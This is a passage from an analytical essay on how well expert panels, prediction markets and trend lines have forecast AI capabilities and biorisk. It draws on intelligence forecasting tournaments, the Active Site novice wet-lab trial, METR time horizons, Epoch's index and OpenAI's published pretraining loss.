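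Analysts' written forecasts have done much better elsewhere. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 2,013 forecasts that used verbal probabilities and found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. US agencies could find out how good their own analysts are by scoring their estimates, but they do not do this systematically, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

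### How much the secrets were worth

None of these studies isolates the value of secret information. To do that, a study would have to give classified material to a random half of its forecasters, then combine each half's forecasts in the same way. The comparison between the public and classified markets comes closest. Their tie suggests that secret information added little on those questions, but the two groups also differed in training, motivation and time, so a disadvantage in something else could have cancelled out an advantage from secret information.

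Access to secret information can also make forecasts worse. The same commenter on the Arb review cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. An analyst who reads an intercepted boast about a coming attack may trust it more than public signs that the attack is unlikely.

The choice of questions matters even more, because forecasters can only be scored on events that someone can confirm. The classified market often settled its questions from BBC or Reuters reports, and events that reach the news usually leave public clues beforehand. Secret information should help most where there are few such clues, such as when forecasting whether a government has a hidden weapons programme. An AI company's unreleased test result is closer to that case, because it may show that the capability already exists. The tournament is therefore good evidence that combining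 forecasts carefully can make up for missing some secrets, but it gives little reason to think that outsiders could do without unreleased test results.

### A market that officials rarely used

The classified market opened in 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled a planned public market on Middle Eastern politics. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, and it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

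They interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that a crowd would devalue their expertise, and 56% said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities. Almost half said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% thought the system was too hard to use or understand. The interviewees all knew the forecasting programmes and many had links to them, so they may have viewed the technology more favourably than their colleagues would. The National Intelligence Council at first took responsibility for building the market's forecasts into intelligence analysis, but then handed the programme back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside the agency's research mandate.

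## Expert panels on AI progress and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the methods of the intelligence tournament to AI. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, co-led the Good Judgment Project. The institute has run two surveys on whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic, and later results have tested parts of both. AI systems improved much faster than the first panel expected, but they helped people in a laboratory much less than the second panel expected.

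### A virology test passed years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey. Its panel had 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

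The researchers listed 13 things AI might become able to do and asked when each would happen. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Most of the panel expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on both studies, reports that o3 also beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. By then, AI could probably also do a second thing on the list, which was to give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. A government that planned to have safeguards ready by the panel's date would have been at least five years late.

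The panel also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. A safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the risk is 1.5% but not if it is 0.3%, so the timing error matters a great deal if the conditional estimate is right.

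The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and hard to trick, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, cutting its probability by 0.85 percentage points is worth up to $8.5 billion a year. Nobody can check this figure against past outcomes, but officials can compare it with the cost of screening.

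### A laboratory trial that went worse than expected

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site directly tested whether AI models can help beginners carry out experiments, as opposed to answering questions about them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and almost no instructions. The main measure was how many finished three core tasks, which together imitate creating a virus from its genetic sequence but use a virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

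The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the medians below. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
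|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group finished all three tasks. Bad luck can't explain the gap between forecast and result in the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about one in 300. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is easier to defend, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

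The evidence that the panel was wrong about how much AI helps is much weaker. So few novices succeeded that Hong and colleagues had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled data from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. The ratio of 2.3 in the panel's forecasts is just inside that range. The trial does clearly refute the idea that a quarter or more of these novices would succeed.

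The virologists' large error therefore came mostly from overestimating novices. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, but their forecast of AI's relative benefit was the smallest in the table and close to the pooled estimate. Perhaps people who learned laboratory work under supervision forget how hard it would be to learn alone. Hong and colleagues made a similar mistake when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of 19% and 40%. They expected growing cells to be difficult, but more than half of each group managed it, while fewer than a fifth of either group completed either of the other two core tasks.

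The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between virologists and the rest, or between superforecasters and the experts. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples. Of the 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This fits the COVID-19 replication study, in which research experience made no clear difference. But all 12 questions are about one trial, so a single surprise about how novices perform affects every answer.

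### Why test scores rose faster than real help

The two surprises are compatible because a test measures what a model can do with a well-posed question. Experts wrote the questions in the virology test, using the right technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though a photograph can help find a fault. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

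AI helps novices far more when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. One could conclude that manual skill is the remaining barrier and will stay one for a long time.

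*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the Active Site trial that weakens that conclusion. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They examined a planning step in one of the core tasks, which can be done with only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants as getting this step right because the materials they requested included the correct ones. But many had also requested wrong materials, and used those instead. In their final attempt, only 29 were working from a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

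That 41% probably overestimates how the others would have done with the right plan, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice from the models clearly explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, so this part of the barrier could disappear much faster than a lack of manual skill.

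The requirement to finish all three tasks also hid smaller gains. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that failing any one task means failing overall, so one or two lucky participants can change the headline figure. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Organisers who want early warning should track such steps, because they can show progress even when hardly anyone finishes the whole sequence.

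Active Site says it will repeat the trial, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The closest recent work, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), has no human participants and tests AI agents on 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. The best evidence on what novices can do with AI in a laboratory therefore concerns models from the summer of 2025.

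METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions. Finding the money was less difficult than finding people to run the trial, which took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether test scores still indicate real help, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. That seems right when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it works less well for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it after a worrying result.

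### From a capability to a risk

The second panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would lead to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If a safeguard would prevent such an outbreak and costs 0.1% of the loss, it would be worth buying by the highest quarter's estimates but not by the lowest quarter's.

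Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the respondents' estimates would be if a 2026 repeat of the trial went differently. The median was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

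The second survey gives a reason to doubt such conditional answers. The first panel's experts had estimated that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. By the time of the second survey AI had done so, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so their estimates aren't strictly comparable, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. People may overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds, or they may have decided that the test meant less once a model had passed it. Either way, a government that uses a panel's conditional estimates in a plan should survey experts again when the condition is met.

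The panel's forecasts for future trials have a different weakness. For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and half the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, that range amounts to about one person, while chance alone would commonly move the result by three percentage points or more. For 2030, the median was only 11%. The forecasters seem to have moved close to the 2025 result. That is sensible if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill, but much less so if it was bad advice. The forecasters gave these answers before the SecureBio and RAND analysis came out.

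### Earlier forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had been underestimating AI test scores for years before the virology test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, sponsored a forecasting contest with cash prizes. The forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Most of the important questions concern the distant future, but 38 shorter-term ones had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated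 members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

The tie is weak evidence about whom to ask about AI, because it covers all the subjects together. The AI questions included language models' scores on three tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Faster improvement in language models could have raised all three scores, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. But forecasters made the same kind of error in 2021, in 2022 and on the virology test, with different participants and tests, so it is quite likely that they generally underestimate test scores.

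Moving every panel's dates earlier to correct for this would have improved all the test-score forecasts, but a similar adjustment to the Active Site forecasts, in favour of more capable AI, would have made them worse. The correction for optimism in replication markets failed in the same way when researchers moved to COVID-19 claims. A panel's past errors on test scores are a guide to its future errors on test scores, but not obviously to its errors on other questions.

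### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to build up a longer record. Members answer new questions roughly every month and write out their reasons, and the panel will run until 2028. It began with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the different kinds of expert hardly differed. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

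The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Few of the panel's questions have resolved, so it has no useful overall accuracy score yet, but two early results are consistent with the older studies. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

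That miss was smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader commented on the institute's post. A score of 33% means five problems, and the experts' forecast meant about two. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. It still reached in weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

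The other early result concerns METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time rather than half the time. It was 1.5 hours when the eighth round began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

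The experts' longer forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter one. They expected the time horizon to multiply by 2.3 in the last eight months of 2026. Reaching eight hours would then take a further 2.4-fold increase, which they did not expect until 2030, at least three years later. It seems more likely that many gave a cautious date without working out what it implied than that they expected progress to slow sharply. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028, which is more consistent with their own short-term forecast. Organisers could catch such inconsistencies by showing panel members the growth rate their answers imply.

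Because the panel repeats some questions, readers can also see how fast its members' opinions change. In the first and eighth rounds, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, both groups moved slightly in the direction of the evidence, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

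### A misreported question

The panel's most quoted early result was partly a reporting error. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any software engineer. In fact, members had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each came closest to reality.

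Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Both should forecast a 23% share, though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance. A reader can't tell from the forecasts alone which belief a forecaster holds, and so can't convert them into a probability of rapid progress.

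The panel also votes on which description fits best, so a majority for the rapid scenario wouldn't mean that everything in it had happened. The institute corrected its report after readers raised both points. Predicting a later panel's verdict is a reasonable way to score a question with no clear outcome, but readers will nearly always mistake the result for the probability of the event itself.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a second complaint about the institute's summaries. It says the institute's post on the fifth round made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, when the full report was more qualified. Good Judgment has a commercial stake here too, but its complaint is still a reason to read the exact question before acting on a panel's number.

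### 2027 or 2050

In the eighth round, the panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel reaches that agreement this century, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

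The published median of 2050 is conditional on it happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that condition, the forecast gave a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance would therefore reach 50% around 2057, seven years later than the published median.

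The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects something similar far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

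The difference comes partly from the questions. An AI system that does research inside one company need not be for sale or able to do a lawyer's job, and the panel did not have to assume that governments and companies would let development continue at full speed. The panel also answered six months earlier. But AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would already meet most of the panel's definition, and lower prices and a commercial release seem unlikely to take another 20 years. The disagreement also predates the November update. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, had already given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

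So far, AI has progressed faster than the panels expected but more slowly than in the project's own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

The project also revised its forecasts quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates than before, with somewhat more confidence. The sharp change three months later came from an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 AI's contribution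 would be a factor of only about 1.2. A small group can respond to such evidence within days, which is valuable in a warning system, but its forecast can then rest heavily on one uncertain number. A panel of several hundred people gives steadier forecasts, but for AI test scores this has so far made them late.

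## Trend lines fitted to AI test scores

Expert panels have underestimated AI test scores, and on the virology test they predicted progress would come years later than it did. Forecasters can instead extend the trend in past scores, most often using METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can score. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

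p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, p is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours.

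METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't use an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small changes in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling times again.

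| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a plausible range from under 3 hours to about 12. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview but warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,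 and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Suppose a government wants to know when AI agents will reach a 40-hour time horizon, and the best agent is now at 4 hours. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which takes about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, about 13 months if it doubles every four months, and under ten months if it doubles every 89 days. All three rates come from METR's data, so the forecaster's choice of starting year for the trend line can move the date by more than a year.

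### How much the line depends on the tasks

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because it changed the tasks. The two estimates also used slightly different sets of models. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

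ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example above, that is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month pace. The doubling time could still change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

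The exponential also assumes that a tenfold increase in task length is equally hard anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

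METR's estimates fit this. The time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. The estimates are too uncertain for two intervals to be conclusive, but the 89-day figure probably partly reflects an easy stretch that models have now passed.

### One index from many tests

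Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. It estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Models scored on both an old, easy test and a new, hard one make it possible to put both tests on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the easy test stops being informative. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

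Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% around October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI tested four measures for a speed-up and found one in all except a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such work.

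The index's published scores show how a trend line would have performed across this break. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scores 109, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scores 127. A line through those two points rises by 7.8 points a year and reaches 140 in November 2025. The best model that month, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, a level the line would not have reached until September 2027, almost two years later.

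Refitting the line soon after the break would have caused the opposite error, a forecast that was too high. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and a line from GPT-4 Turbo through o1 reaches 162 by November 2025, eight points too high. These lines are crude, since each is drawn through only two scores, which Epoch AI estimated afterwards, but the UK's epidemic forecasts for the Delta variant were also wrong in both directions.

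A trend line for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI doing research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

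The public scores fit two explanations that lead to very different forecasts. A late one-off gain would leave a steeper but straight trend line, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep bending the line upwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

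### Forecasts from scaling laws

Scaling laws let a forecaster work from the inputs to a model before anyone has tested it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so lower is better. A typical scaling law is:

L = E + k × C^(−γ)

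C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and k and γ come from fits to smaller models. If γ is 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation removes 11% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, a smaller amount, so loss falls more and more slowly if computation grows by a steady factor each year.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, and his researchers know how much computation they plan to use, but outsiders have to guess. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as writing that people often overestimate the computation used to train the company's models.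 Most of those released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each.

Outsiders would also need to know how efficiently a company uses its computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. The corresponding figure for a frontier model is unknown, because leading companies keep their data secret and the experiment was tiny by their standards.

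Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss whatever a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had held out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

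Writing for METR two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

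The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on the fit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that the bend is an artefact of measurement, because there is little test data and OpenAI changed how its models split up text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts this. The change in text splitting came in 2024, so it does not obviously explain a bend in 2026.

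If OpenAI had published each model's loss on release, an outsider could have seen signs of the break quickly. Three months after the break, the new trend line was already 0.034 below the old one, as much as a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. But a single low reading would not have been enough to confirm it. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026, yet GPT-5.2, released between them, was little better than GPT-4. An alarm triggered by one low reading could have gone off a year early. Two or three low readings in a row would probably have confirmed the break by the summer of 2026.

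Outsiders waited nine months for the data and METR needed two days to find the break, so better statistics would have saved almost none of that time.

Public test scores could not substitute for OpenAI's loss data because, according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same point. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Improving that skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat, and OpenAI's balance between improving it and lowering loss has changed over time. The index began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Loss began falling faster in 2026 without a matching change in the index, so anyone tracking only one of the two measures would have missed a break.

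The news contained some clues. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that around March 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Close observers also knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the steep fall came from a backlog of research and will end when the backlog runs out. This simple explanation fits the long flat stretch well, but gw offered it after the record came out. An expert reading the news in March could have expected some improvement, but could not have predicted a factor of seven from those clues.

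Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because it had never gone flat as OpenAI's had. This mildly supports gw's account, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all without an earlier flat period.

### When models outgrow a test

A test stops being informative when the best models solve nearly all of its questions. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Scores plotted as percentages then flatten just below 100%, which can look like slower progress in AI when the test only lacks harder questions.

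A time horizon has no such ceiling, but estimating it becomes guesswork once agents solve most of the longest tasks. Suppose those tasks take people 16 hours and a new agent solves 80% of them. The 50% point then lies beyond every task in the set, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve is assumed to fall (β), which the tasks can't confirm at that length. The horizon is 64 hours if β is 1 and 116 hours if β is 0.7, a difference of more than three months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

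Adding longer tasks helps for a while. METR's January update roughly doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, so METR increasingly has to estimate how long people would take, and the tests are weakest at the task lengths where a warning would matter most.

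### From a score to a danger

Forecasters still have to judge what time horizon would make a given harm possible, such as an attack on a power grid. That is hard because METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while real work is messier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so even if the horizon for a dangerous activity grows at the same rate, the forecast date could be off by years.

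*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on AI performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

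Part of that gap may come from how the two kinds of task were chosen. Test designers remove impossible tasks, while employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If 15% of real requests are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. On the logistic curve with β at 1, that requirement cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length, so a 33-fold gap would still leave a factor of eight to explain. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for employees.

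Test scores don't always exaggerate danger, because an attacker may be able to keep trying where an employee has to be reliable. If an agent breaks into a network in 20% of independent attempts and nobody notices the failures, it has an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. That figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and retrying doesn't help with a task the agent can't do at all. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time across all these tasks, but ten attempts solve only 67% of them.

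The same 50% success rate can mean very different things for different harms, and a time horizon averaged over software, machine-learning and security tasks is a poor measure of attack skill. The Active Site trial showed the same problem in biology, where novices with AI did badly in the laboratory.

### Trends against intuition

People who rely on trend lines usually accept these limits but argue that the lines have still predicted better than expert intuition. This claim can be tested only roughly because, according to Sarma and colleagues, the field has few resolved forecasts. Dated forecasts of cyberattack scores seem to be even rarer.

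The cleanest test uses METR's original tasks. In early 2025, METR's data supported two trend lines, with time horizons doubling every seven months since 2019 and possibly every four months since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. The table extends both lines by nine months and compares them with other forecasts of agents' scores.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
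|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, from February 2025 | 137 minutes in November 2025 | 289 minutes |
| Four-month doubling, from February 2025 | 266 minutes in November 2025 | 289 minutes |
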